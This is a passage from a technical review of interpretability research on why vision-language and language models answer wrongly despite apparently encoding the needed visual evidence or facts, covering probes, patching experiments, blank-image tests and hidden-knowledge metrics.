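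The colour probe applies the logit lens to the tokens inside a box around the object. If the object is yellow, the probe counts how many other colour words rank below "yellow" at each layer, and a small classifier turns these counts into a decision. A second probe checks whether the model's representations distinguish the object's region from the rest of the picture. In these models the visual tokens come before the question and can't be influenced by it, so the colour probe can't pick up an answer suggested by the question.

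The probes found the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since they can be wrong, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let A be the share of errors in which the evidence is truly missing. The probes find nothing in at least some of these cases, so

P(nothing found) ≥ A × P(nothing found | evidence missing)

Dividing by the last term gives an upper limit on A. Nobody can observe that term directly, so the researchers replaced it with the rate at which the probes found nothing after noise was added to the object. For LLaVA's errors, the probes found nothing in 15.6% of the original pictures and, judging from the published bound, in about 69% of the noisy ones. A is then at most 0.156/0.69, or about 23%, so at least 77.5% of the errors involved evidence that the model had but didn't use. For Qwen the minimum is 61.0%.

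The bound holds only if the probes find nothing at least as often when evidence is truly missing as when the object is noisy. That may not be true, because noise hides the object's identity as well as its colour. If an encoder recognised a banana but lost its colour, the language model's layers could still rank "yellow" higher by association, and the probe would detect evidence of a colour that the encoder never passed on. The probe is also given the object's location, while the model must find the object among more than a dozen others. It would also help to know how often the probe would find "evidence" for the model's wrong answer.

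The researchers then increased the attention from the text to the object's region at every layer, without changing the picture or the encoder's output. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of those in which they hadn't. The difference supports the distinction between missing and unused evidence, because extra attention should help only if there is useful evidence to attend to. But since it also corrected some errors in which the probes had found no evidence, the probes must have missed some or extra attention can change an answer in other ways. About three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so most of them weren't caused by too little attention alone.

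Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, also found answers in the middle layers of vision-language models that the models didn't give. He then tested them by patching, which means copying internal states from one run into another. In three models, copying the state of a whole layer didn't make the model give the encoded answer, and the only causal effect he found came from a single attention head in one of them. We would expect this result if the rest of the model is disconnected from the information, but also if the probe had found a pattern that the model never uses to answer such questions.

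### Testing models with a blank picture

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, divide the process into three stages and test each by replacing the picture with a black one. They check whether the model's output reflects the missing picture, whether its absence changes the next-token probabilities, and whether the model still answers the question.

For the first stage, they take statements such as "The image is completely black" and compute S, the average log probability per token, with each picture. The score is the largest increase among the statements a:

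LAD = maxₐ [S(a | black picture) − S(a | original picture)]

The model passes if the score is above 1.5, which means that the tokens of some statement became about 4.5 times as probable on average. For the second stage, they compare the probabilities p that the model gives to possible next tokens with the original picture to the probabilities q that it gives with the black one:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

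The researchers average this difference over the 30% of positions where it is greatest. If the average is at most 1, they conclude that the answer hardly depends on the picture. For the third stage, they read the response to the black picture.

| Output reflects the missing picture | Token probabilities change | Response to the black picture | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not considered | Not considered | Perceptual blindness |
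| Yes | Little | Not considered | Language shortcut |
| Yes | Substantially | Answers anyway | Visual sycophancy |
| Yes | Substantially | Refuses or says it is blank | Robust refusal |

With a language shortcut, the words of the question largely determine the response, so the picture makes little difference. With visual sycophancy, the picture does make a difference, but the model invents an answer when it is missing. (Hong and Quan use "sycophancy" for giving the kind of answer a user would expect. Nobody in the test pressures the model or expresses an opinion.)

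Nine open models each answered 1,000 questions about objects, positions, counts and everyday knowledge. Visual sycophancy accounted for 28.1% of all cases and refusal for 47.8%, but the rates varied greatly between models.

| Model | Accuracy with the picture | Perceptual blindness | Language shortcut | Visual sycophancy | Robust refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.8% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 98.0% |
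| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.1% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.5% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 40.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1% | 0.1% | 27.5% | 25.5% | 46.9% |
| Molmo2-4B | 71.3% | 42.8% | 25.2% | 31.9% | 0.1% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 69.0% | 1.6% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 18.4% |
| Pixtral-12B | 66.9% | 5.3% | 14.8% | 71.8% | 8.1% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Molmo2-4B were about equally accurate on ordinary pictures, but Molmo2-4B almost never refused to answer questions about a black image. Visual sycophancy was more common in larger models, rising from 25.5% to 40.1% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 34.3% to 48.0% in Llama 3.2. It nearly disappeared in the next Qwen generation, Qwen3-VL. Hong and Quan suspect that Qwen3-VL's later training taught it to refuse, though they can't rule out other changes.

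Earlier versions of the paper put visual sycophancy at 75.9%, because their test counted many explicit refusals as invented answers. The corrected classification still depends on debatable choices. Raising the threshold in the second stage from 0.5 to 2 cuts visual sycophancy from 35.8% to 14.7%. Replacing the black picture with random noise cuts it from 40.1% to 6.9% in Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but raises it from 25.5% to 46.2% in the 7B version. The model also refused in 505 of the 1,672 cases classified as language shortcuts.

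The label "perceptual blindness" is also misleading. Hong and Quan describe it as a failure of the encoder, but their probes distinguished black pictures from ordinary ones with at least 99% accuracy in every model, including Molmo2-4B. The hidden states therefore contained the difference even when the model's output didn't reflect it.

Black pictures test what a model does without evidence, which may not explain why it gets normal pictures wrong. The scores from the first two stages barely predicted which answers about the original pictures were right. Detecting that a picture is black is also much easier than using a small detail in a normal one. Qwen3-VL-8B refused to answer about black pictures in at least 92.7% of cases, yet in Shi's test it answered questions about printed text less accurately from the image than from its own transcript. A model that invents an answer about a black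 picture is clearly guessing, so a developer could reduce such answers by rewarding abstention, without improving the model's vision.

### Which tasks favour each explanation

The evidence that visual detail is lost is strongest for orientation, viewpoint and relative position in models with CLIP-type encoders. These encoders do badly at such distinctions even when tested without a language model, larger ones are hardly better, and adding DINOv2's vectors helps. Very small text may well be lost too, since enlarging the characters made much more of it readable in Shi's test.

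The case that models retain visual detail but don't use it is strongest when a model has to match points between pictures or name an obvious property of an object, such as its colour. Colours have common names, so the lack of a word can't explain all the failures on these tasks.

Both explanations can apply to one task, such as matching the same point in two views. DINOv2 by itself matched 82% of the points and CLIP 53%, so CLIP had lost detail, or at least made it harder to read. But the model built on CLIP scored only 18%, so it failed to use much of the detail that remained. Replacing CLIP with DINOv2 doesn't help while that second problem persists, and the model built on DINOv2 scored 17%.

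It is harder to tell whether counts are lost or ignored. In the matching test by Tong and colleagues, no CLIP-type encoder correctly matched more than 40% of the pairs that differed in number. Yet the probes of El-Shangiti and colleagues could read the number of objects from hidden states, and those of Vo and colleagues could detect an extra leg from the encoder's output. An encoder passes the matching test only if its vector for the picture resembles its vector for the right description, whereas a probe learns from labelled examples where the count is stored. An encoder could therefore preserve a number without connecting it to the word for that number. The probes were also tested on simpler or more uniform pictures, which may have been easier to encode.

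Some failures fit neither explanation well. *SemVink* (2025) studied pictures that contain hidden text or objects, which people can often see by squinting. Models usually missed them at full size but found them when the researchers shrank the picture. Shrinking a picture can't add information, so the full-size version must have contained the hidden content. According to the paper, the many visual tokens for background detail drew attention away from the overall shape.

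When researchers can't probe an encoder, they can ask the model about a detail in another way. In Wu and Latecki's test, the models that failed to compare the colours of the frisbee and the dress could still name each colour separately. Their encoders can't have lost the colours, so the errors must have arisen later. But a model's failure on every question about a detail doesn't prove that the encoder lost it, because the language model may be unable to use the detail however the question is put.

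## Facts recalled from a name but not from a picture

A vision-language model can recognise what a picture shows and know the fact a user asks about, but still fail to connect the two. Suppose a user shows a model a photograph of the Sydney Opera House and asks who designed the building. The model has to identify the building and then recall that its architect was Jørn Utzon. We can test these steps separately by asking what building the photograph shows and who designed the Sydney Opera House. If the model answers both questions correctly but names the wrong architect when given only the photograph, neither lost visual detail nor a missing fact explains the error well.

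### The size of the gap

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, built PopVQA, a set of questions about celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos. To control for failed recognition, they asked each model to name the subject of every picture and kept only the subjects it named correctly. They then asked each question in two forms, one that named the subject (the spouse of Robin Williams) and one that showed the picture (the spouse of "the subject of this image"). LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of the questions correctly from the name and 27.6% from the picture. The gap was 12 percentage points for the larger LLaVA-1.6-34B and 4 for Qwen2-VL.

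A model that has named a subject may not recognise it when asked a different question. But to explain the whole gap, LLaVA-1.5-7B would have had to fail to recognise about 39% of the subjects it had just named. The average may even understate how often recall fails, because a picture can also help a model guess. Qwen2-VL answered 44.5% of the questions about paintings correctly from the picture and only 27.6% from the title.

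In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) used stricter controls. They kept a question only if the model identified the picture, answered correctly when given both the picture and the name, and couldn't guess the answer from a meaningless picture. Seven models, including GPT-4V, then averaged 84.7% accuracy from the name alone and 42.05% from the picture alone. This selection favours the name, because a lucky answer when the name was given could help a question qualify, but luck is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The problem also extends beyond stored facts, since the models got only 31.28% of sums right when adding a number to a handwritten digit they could identify, compared with 98.66% when the digit was in the text.

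*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev et al., 2026) tested four open models on 4,863 PopVQA questions. On 14.4–21.0% of the questions, depending on the model, the model recognised the subject, answered wrongly from the picture, and answered correctly once the question named the subject, as in the opera house example. The range was similar for questions about plants and animals. A model counted as recognising the subject if it said "yes" to the right name and "no" to three wrong ones, which random guessing would achieve about one time in 16. Passing this check is easier than producing the name, so some of these failures may still be failures of recognition.

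### Identifying the subject too late

The best-known explanation concerns timing. In Geva and colleagues' account of recall, MLPs in the early layers attach a subject's facts to its name. A picture gives the early layers no name to work on. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, argue that some models identify the subject only in the middle layers, after the layers that would have supplied its facts. For the opera house, the account goes like this:

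| Layers | Question that names the building | Question about the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Early | MLPs add "Utzon" and other associations to the hidden state at the name | MLPs find no recognisable subject and add few facts |
| Middle | Attention carries the relation ("designed by") to the last position | The model identifies the Sydney Opera House |
| Late | Attention extracts "Utzon" | The building's identity is available but its architect isn't, so another name wins |

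Each token passes through the layers only once, so layer 3 can't use an identity that the model works out in layer 15. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) had already proposed this limit for two-step text questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that the higher layers often fail to use the intermediate answer even when it is correct. Consistent with this, when Cohen and colleagues asked models for the spouse or parent of the person in a picture, the models often named the person pictured, as if they had completed only the first step.

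Venhoff and colleagues looked for the delay in three LLaVA-style models with large gaps and in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had little or no gap. They added noise to the name or to the visual tokens and estimated which components mattered most to the answer. When the input was a name, early layers at the name and later layers at the last position both mattered. When it was a picture, Gemma and Qwen still relied on both early layers at the visual tokens and later layers at the last position, but the LLaVA models relied only on the later layers. The researchers also trained probes to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. The probes did poorly until the middle-to-late layers in the LLaVA models but did well from the start in Gemma and Qwen.

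Those probes read the hidden states of the question's tokens, so they show when the object's identity reaches those tokens, but the visual tokens may contain it earlier. Cohen and colleagues tested this by holding the visual tokens' hidden states fixed from the first layer to about layer 20, so the language model couldn't process them in those layers. A version of LLaVA-MORE, one of the LLaVA-style models, could still name almost half of the subjects it had named before.

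If late identification causes the gap, the gap should be smaller for subjects that a model identifies early. Instead it was slightly larger. In one version of LLaVA-MORE, it was 18.2 points for subjects identified early and 15.4 for those identified late, and in another it was 18.3 and 17.0. But the models were also more accurate from the name on subjects they identified early, so their accuracy had further to fall. As a share of accuracy from the name, the loss was 41% for early subjects and 45% for late ones in the first version, and 44% and 50% in the second. Early identification therefore helps only a little. The delay may come mainly from moving the identity from the visual tokens to the question, as Cohen and colleagues suggest.

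### Feeding later representations back

If timing is the problem, it should help to give the early layers a more developed representation of the picture. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, tried this with back-patching, which *Hopping Too Late* had used on text. They ran a model once and recorded the visual tokens' hidden states in its later layers, where these states were more like those for matching text. They then ran the model again with the recorded states inserted into earlier layers, so that it processed them a second time.

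Across three models and five tasks, including counting and arithmetic, back-patching raised accuracy on pictures by an average of 4.6 points and closed about 32% of the gap with text. It usually helped less on text prompts, so the extra processing alone doesn't explain the gain. But on factual recall, accuracy rose by only 0.3 points in Qwen2-VL, 1.8 in Gemma 3 12B and 2.4 in Pixtral-12B. Nikankin and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and reported the best one, which tends to inflate small gains.

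Venhoff and colleagues tested back-patching on 100 questions for each of the three LLaVA-style models. Each model had answered its questions wrongly from the picture, while the text model it was built on had answered them correctly from the name. Back-patching corrected 13% of the errors. The researchers corrected 35% by recording the outputs of the text model's early MLPs as it read the name and copying them into the early layers of the vision-language model. Copying them to a random position corrected 16%.

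The 35% figure is weaker support for the timing account than it seems. The researchers chose the position for the copied outputs that most favoured the text model's answer, and that answer was always correct. The outputs also came from a run that had the name, so they may have supplied facts that the vision-language model couldn't have produced from the picture at any layer. The experiment does show that the later layers can use such facts once they are present. Back-patching is a fairer test because it uses only the picture, and it gives the timing account little support where facts are concerned. That result isn't decisive either, because early MLPs may not respond to hidden states in the form they take in later layers.

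### Alignment and training

A rival explanation is poor alignment, meaning that visual tokens don't have the form in which the language model normally receives a subject. Venhoff and colleagues found that the visual tokens of LLaVA-style models were almost at right angles to the vectors for words, with an average cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.08. Vectors for two unrelated words can also be nearly at right angles, so this figure alone is weak evidence of poor alignment.

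*LatentLens* (2026) compared visual tokens with hidden states from every layer instead. On entering the language model, the visual tokens most resembled text hidden states from a middle layer, such as layer 8 in one model and layer 16 in another. A picture may therefore arrive with meaningful content, but in a form that the early layers don't usually receive. If so, alignment and timing are parts of one explanation, because the early MLPs would fail to respond to the picture however clearly it showed the opera house. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, report a compatible result from the small model PaliGemma-3B. When they replaced the visual tokens' late hidden states with early ones, the output barely changed, so the layers in between had apparently done little to them. However, they prompted the model to count objects, not to recall a fact.

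The gap could also come from too little training on factual questions about pictures. Qwen2.5-VL, like LLaVA, attaches an image encoder to a finished language model, but its developers trained it on more than 4 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. Its gap is small or absent. Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which training on factual questions about pictures helped models use knowledge from pretraining. More training may teach a model to identify subjects early, in which case too little training would explain the delay. Nobody has separated the effect of factual questions from the effect of seeing more pictures. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same images, one with factual questions and one with captions.

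The gap is small for models trained on images from the start, which are the last three in the table. It shows some results from Venhoff and colleagues, who asked each model 1,000 questions about pictures it had identified correctly. In the first five rows, the scores from the name are those of the text model that the vision-language model was built on. In the last two columns, the models had to reason briefly before answering.

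| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66% | 63% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

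With 1,000 questions, a gap of 3 or 4 points could largely be chance. But equal scores don't mean that a model answers the same questions correctly from the name and from the picture. Gemma 3 12B has no gap here, but it was one of the four models in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, which found that at least 14.4% of PopVQA questions were answered correctly only when the model was given the name. That figure leaves out questions that a model gets right only from the picture. An average score includes both kinds, so they can cancel out. Training on images from the start seems to remove the overall disadvantage of pictures, but whether a model recalls a particular fact can still depend on whether the user names the subject or shows a picture of it.

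### Refusing to identify people

The gap can't be caused mainly by models withholding answers about people they recognise, which might happen because some developers train their models not to identify people from photographs. Ashok and colleagues used everyday objects, foods, landmarks and digits, with no named people, and still found that accuracy fell by half. When Cohen and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, the gap was 22 points for landmarks and 20 for celebrities.

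Refusals could still contribute in some models. Qwen2-VL's gap was 12.5 points for celebrities and only 1.5 for landmarks, as we would expect if it refused questions about people more often, but Cohen and colleagues don't report how many of its wrong answers were refusals. Their method also leaves out any person a model refuses to name, so it can't measure the full effect of refusals.

### Naming the subject first

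If a model writes down "Sydney Opera House" before answering, the name passes through every layer as text, so the early MLPs can supply its facts. In the reasoning condition of the table, Venhoff and colleagues had models describe the picture, identify the subject, summarise what they knew about it and then answer. This closed all or nearly all of the gap for Pixtral-Large, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and half of it for LLaVA-1.5-13B. The gap didn't narrow for LLaVA-MORE-8B, and it widened for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

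These exceptions are hard for the timing account to explain, because both models had already named the subjects correctly in a separate question. The researchers attribute the drop in LLaVA-1.5-7B to poorly structured responses, and a weak model may also misidentify a subject while writing a longer description. Where reasoning did help, naming the subject may not have been the only reason, because the models also summarised related facts, and these help with recall in text too.

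For models trained to think before answering, recognizing the subject of a picture now seems to be a larger problem than recalling facts about it. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four such models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 12B, on 1,257 factual questions about pictures. In 76.3% of the errors, the model misidentified the subject in its thinking, and giving it the correct name fixed 84.9% of those errors. So at most about a quarter of the errors could have come from failing to recall a fact about a correctly identified subject.

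A model's failure to recognize the subject of a picture can itself be a failure of recall. Min and colleagues took pictures that a model identified in some attempts but not in others, so it evidently could connect the picture with the name. They inserted a sentence into a failed attempt just before the first wrong guess. A distinctive detail, such as the keys that traditionally identify Saint Peter, raised the success rate by 13.3 points, whereas a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1. But they used only details from which another model could name the subject without seeing the picture, so the first model may have inferred the name from the text alone rather than made better use of the picture.

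## Whether internal states show knowledge

Many of the arguments so far depend on probes. When a probe recovers the right count, colour or name from a model's hidden states but the model answers wrongly, researchers often conclude that the model had the knowledge and failed to use it. But the probe's success may come from its own training or from clues in the data. If that is usually the reason, missing information explains more hallucinations than probe results suggest.

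### Knowledge as a ranking

The most developed case for hidden knowledge comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge in a way that applies equally to a model's output and its hidden states. For a given question, let A be the set of correct answers, W a set of plausible wrong ones, and S any method that uses the model to score an answer. Knowledge, K, is the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

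K = (number of pairs with S(correct) > S(wrong)) / (|A| × |W|)

Knowledge is perfect if K = 1, which means that every correct answer outranks every wrong one. A random ranking gives K = 0.5 on average.

Suppose a model names Ruth Marsden as the author of an invented novel, *The Tin Harbour*, when the correct answer is Ruth Abelard. The table gives made-up scores for that answer and four wrong ones.

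| Candidate | Probability of writing the name | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Abelard (correct) | 0.012 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Ruth Marsden | 0.480 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Helen Cole | 0.150 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Ian Frost | 0.080 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Clare Dunn | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| K | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1 |

The first two columns come from the model's output. For the second, researchers show the model the question and a proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is correct. The last column comes from a probe that reads the hidden state after the model has processed the question and the proposed answer. A model has hidden knowledge in this sense if an internal method such as the probe gives a clearly higher average K than every method based on the output. Here the relative gap is (1 − 0.75)/0.75, or 33%.

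### Correct answers that a model never gives

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who wrote a book, whom a person married, which company makes a product and which record label represents a musician. These are hard to guess because each has so many possible answers. The models answered every question once with greedy decoding and 1,000 times with sampling, and another language model graded the answers. For 64% of the questions, the samples didn't include the correct answer as the dataset gives it, so the researchers added it to the candidate answers.

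The probe gave a higher K than any output-based method for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. (If the best output-based method ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, for example, a gap of 40% would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly.)

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate for 9% of the questions, even though the model had never generated it. Judging by the study's labelling figures, a typical question about a spouse had roughly 200 different candidates, so a random ranking would very rarely put the correct answer first.

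One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" about 1% and "Volvo Buses" almost none. The researchers counted both Volvo answers as correct and compared each with four wrong ones, for a total of eight pairs. The correct answer scored higher in three pairs when scored by Gemma's probability of writing it, in five when scored by Gemma's judgement of it, and in all eight when scored by the probe.

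This example is less convincing than it looks because both correct answers contain the word "Volvo", which is also in the question, and none of the wrong answers do. A rule that preferred answers sharing a word with the question would also have ranked all eight pairs correctly. Questions about spouses may contain a similar clue, since spouses often share a surname. But the clue should be less common in questions about authors and record labels, where the probe also did better than the output-based methods.

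This hidden knowledge is also hard to use. When the researchers chose the sampled answer with the highest probe score, average accuracy rose from 21.2% with greedy decoding to only 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added correct answers missing from the samples, which a developer couldn't do without already having those answers. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained just 1 point when the probe chose from its own samples, so a large gap doesn't mean many errors are easy to fix.

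### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested for knowledge without a probe. They showed a model three solved examples and had it answer each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were. For three open models, 65–67% of the TriviaQA questions counted as known and 29–32% as unknown, with very few in between.

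The researchers then changed the prompt to see whether the models would get known questions wrong. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. When the prompt told it to be truthful and accurate, it answered "Arctic fox". Across several kinds of prompt, the models gave wrong answers to 4–6% of the known questions from TriviaQA and 7–14% of those from Natural Questions, another public collection. (The new prompts also had one solved example instead of three, which may account for some of the errors.)

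A model can therefore make an error whether or not it knows the answer, and whether or not it is certain. Simhi and colleagues were most concerned about confident errors on questions the model knew the answer to, which they call certainty misalignment. They used three measures of certainty, including the probability of the answer's first token, and set the cut-off for confidence where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, the questions and the measure, 9–43% of the errors on known questions were confident. If a model got 10% of its known questions wrong, about 1–4% of its answers to known questions would be confident errors.

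Instruction tuning seems to make these errors more confident. About a fifth of base Mistral's errors on known questions had a certainty of at least 0.5, compared with at least 0.9 for about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors. Confident errors also tended to recur on the same questions when the prompt changed, so they aren't just random.

However, a model can give six right answers without very strong knowledge. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds between any two tokens. Suppose a model favours the right one-word answer over its only rival by 4 to 1. Sampling at this temperature raises the odds to 16 to 1, so the chance of five right samples is (16/17)⁵, or about 74%. The model could pass the test while giving the wrong answer a probability of 20%, and a new prompt might be enough to put that answer first.

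To check their categories, the researchers added a vector pointing from typical wrong answers toward typical right ones to the models' hidden states. This corrected 13–21% of the TriviaQA errors on known questions and 5–7% of those on unknown ones. The difference supports the distinction between the two groups. But changing the prompt had already changed the models' answers to the known questions, so those answers may just be easier to change.

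### True and false answers from the same association

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. Their main example is Barack Obama, whom many texts mention together with Chicago. A model can use this association to complete a true sentence about his career or a false one about his birthplace, which was Honolulu. If the model produces both in the same way, its hidden states will give little sign that one is false. (In the paper, the true sentence is that Obama studied in Chicago. He actually taught there, but the argument doesn't depend on this detail.)

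Other errors don't come from an association with the subject. For example, a model with no information about Brenda Johnston may just name a plausible city, such as Portland, when asked to complete a sentence about where she was born.

To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. They then blocked attention from the last position to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. By this test, 1,406 of LLaMA's 8,787 errors (16%) were associated.

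They then tested how well several signals distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The scores below are AUROC values, which give the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen error as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
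| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

All the signals detected unassociated errors well, but none detected associated errors reliably. A subject's page views, which contain no information about the model, detected LLaMA's unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did. A detector that seems to identify false answers may therefore be identifying obscure subjects. The associated errors that the signals don't reliably detect are more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of LLaMA's answers about the most popular group and 1% of those about the least popular.

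Cheang and colleagues also trained LLaMA to refuse questions it had answered wrongly. It then refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but when they trained it on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to those.

Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because of how the researchers sorted the errors. They selected errors that depended on the subject at least as much as a typical correct answer did, so both groups were bound to show strong attention to the subject. The probes' scores of up to 0.69 are also better than guessing, which suggests that hidden states contain some information about truth even in these cases.

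The Obama study's findings are compatible with those of *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, because the two studies tested different things. The probes in the Obama study predicted whether an answer was wrong by comparing it with answers to other questions. In *Inside-Out*, the probe compared candidate answers to the same question after the model had processed each one. A probe might be unable to detect from a model's hidden states that "Chicago" is wrong, yet still rank "Honolulu" above it when researchers supply both names. Hidden knowledge that lets a probe rank supplied answers doesn't imply that the model can detect its own mistakes.

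### What a probe learns from its labels

Researchers train a probe on answers they have labelled correct or incorrect, so the knowledge it seems to find could come from the labels. In the simplest form of this objection, the probe learns the tested facts from the labels. Gekhman and colleagues ruled this out by training their probe on 2,000 questions about facts that weren't in the test. Training on half as many questions gave similar results.

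A more serious possibility is that the probe learns clues that tend to accompany correct answers, such as how difficult the question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. In most cases, hidden states from a different model worked about as well as the model's own. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe could do well just by identifying questions that were hard for all of them.

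The researchers then tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% over the other model's states for factual questions and none for mathematics. Most of the information in such a probe is therefore available from outside the model, but a small part seems to come from the model's own memory.

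Question difficulty can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because each ranking compares candidate answers to the same question. They also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, so that it would learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones instead of known questions from unknown ones.

The form of an answer can also help predict whether it is correct. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models to write conclusions that followed from given premises. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than hidden states did. With carefully checked labels, the AUROC for a 4-billion-parameter model was 0.95 using the text features and 0.82 using the hidden states. The text features predicted correctness well because the models often failed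 by writing fragments.

Names leave less room than full sentences for clues in the wording, but *Inside-Out* doesn't rule them out. In the probe's training data, every correct answer matched the dataset's wording, while the wrong answers were sampled at a high temperature, which tends to produce unusual text. The probe may therefore have learned to score answers higher when they look like dataset entries. This would matter most for questions where the model never generated the correct answer, because that answer was then the only candidate taken from the dataset. Researchers could check for this by adding another question's correct answer to the candidates, such as the author of a different book, and measuring how often the probe ranks it first.

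### Recognising an answer and producing it

The probe reads a hidden state that already includes a candidate answer, so it tests something closer to recognition than recall. A model that can't name the author of *The Tin Harbour* when given the title might still connect the two when it processes the name "Ruth Abelard". It could start from the answer and use an association that works only in that direction, as with multiple-choice versions of reversed questions. Some of the correct answers that the models never generated could be ones they recognize only in this way.

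Gekhman and colleagues accept that recognizing an answer differs from producing it, and their definition counts recognition as knowledge. They compare the models to people who have a word on the tip of their tongue. *Before the Word* (2026) studies small models that fail to produce a name but succeed in a related selection task. It cautions that the comparison with people concerns a pattern of results, not a shared mechanism.

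But recognition alone can't explain the 40% gap. In every comparison, the best output-based method was to ask the model whether a candidate was correct, which also gives the model the candidate, and the probe still ranked more pairs correctly than that method did.

A different objection is that the information may be present in the output but researchers read the output badly. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, which looks like a clear case of hidden knowledge. But the model's own logits already contained most of that information. They used the margin

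m = logit of "YES" − logit of "NO"

The margin was always positive, so the answer was always "YES", but the margin tended to be larger for valid conclusions. Without a probe, the margin alone distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the cut-off from zero to a value chosen on other problems raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In Qwen3-8B, the probe scored 0.989 and the margin 0.980, so the probe found hardly anything that was missing from the margin.

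A badly placed cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the candidates, which doesn't change when the cut-off moves. The comparison between the probe and the margin is more relevant, and the probe's advantage there nearly disappeared in the larger model. But the prompts for the logic problems included all the premises, so we don't know whether the advantage would also shrink for facts stored in a model's weights.

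The definition of hidden knowledge also makes the gap easier to overstate than to rule out. It requires one internal method to do better than every output-based method, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three output-based methods. They also trained the probe on thousands of labelled answers, while the output-based methods had none. A better prompt might narrow the gap. Llama's gap was small largely because Llama was good at judging candidate answers when asked, so some of the difference between Llama and Gemma may come from how well each responded to that request.

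### When methods disagree

Even methods that read the same hidden states can disagree. Ruscio and Thompson found that whether a token was readable depended on the method, so they describe a token as readable by a particular method and avoid saying that the model knows it. K also measures knowledge relative to a scoring method. K may be low only because the method was poor, and even a high K doesn't show that the model uses the information.

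Probabilities can provide evidence without a trained probe, but they are also open to different interpretations. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model only on Classical Chinese texts, without instruction tuning. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a text of n tokens is less probable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

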